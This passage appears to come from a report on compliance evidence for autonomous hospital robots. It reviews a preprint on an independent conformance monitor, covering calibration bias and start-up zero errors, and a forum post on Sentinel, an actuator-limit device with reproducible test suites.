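Most of the operating record comes from the validator itself, whose log can't include commands it never received. In August 2026, *Valid Compliance Evidence for Fleets of Autonomous Robots* proposed an Independent Conformance Monitor to record how robots behave. The preprint sets out eleven requirements, each derived from a legal duty or a physical constraint and each with a test that an outside party can carry out.

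The monitor responds too slowly for real-time control, so it produces evidence rather than braking the robot. The hospital would still need its speed monitor and scanner.

Another constraint concerns calibration. Suppose the monitor's speed sensor always reads 2% too low and also has random errors with a standard deviation of 0.05 m/s. After averaging n independent readings, the typical random error is

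0.05 / √n

Taking more readings reduces the random uncertainty in the average, to 0.0005 m/s with 10,000 readings, but it doesn't reduce the 2% error. A robot moving steadily at 0.81 m/s would still appear to be moving at 0.794 m/s, which is within the limit.

The preprint's third warning concerns start-up. If the robot is already rolling at 0.3 m/s when the monitor switches on and sets its zero point, the monitor will subtract 0.3 m/s from every reading and record a speed of 1.1 m/s as 0.8 m/s. The check no longer works, but nothing in the log shows this. The hospital could guard against this error by having the monitor measure a known speed after every start, for example on a test stand with rollers.

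These are good reasons to test the monitor as carefully as the validator. But the preprint hasn't been peer reviewed and includes no empirical validation, so it can't support a claim that such monitors detect more failures in practice.

*Making actuator-boundary safety claims reproducible (SSC + conformance proposal)*, a forum post, concentrates on the last point before the motor. Its author has been building a prototype device called Sentinel that sits between the controller and the actuator and enforces simple limits on speed, acceleration, effort and position. The more interesting part is the proposed evidence, which anyone should be able to reproduce:

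1. A machine-readable contract states the units, the operating modes, how the machine stops and what evidence the tests must record.
2. A set of test programs tries to exceed the limits and sends malformed and random messages, to see whether the device enforces the limits and keeps working.
3. The results go into a package with the configuration, the software build, the number of times the device froze and the distribution of its delays. A small program then verifies the package.

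The hospital's speed check could use the same method. Another hospital with the same robot could rerun the test with the same 60 malformed messages and compare results, which it couldn't do if the safety file contained only a sentence such as "Engineers tested the check thoroughly."

The proposed figures for delay include the 99th percentile, the time within which 99% of responses arrive. This is useful for comparing devices but too weak for a safety requirement. At 1,200 commands a day, 12 would take longer, and the percentile doesn't show how much longer. The speed check handles late commands by making each command expire after 10 ms.

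The post's author asks whether the device would cause so many needless stops that people would bypass it, and whether limits at the motor matter much compared with errors in perception and planning. Both doubts are reasonable. A speed limit at the motor, for example, would not stop the tablets from going to the waste room. The post is a request for comments and funding and reports no test results, so the hospital could adopt its test methods but would have to produce the evidence itself.
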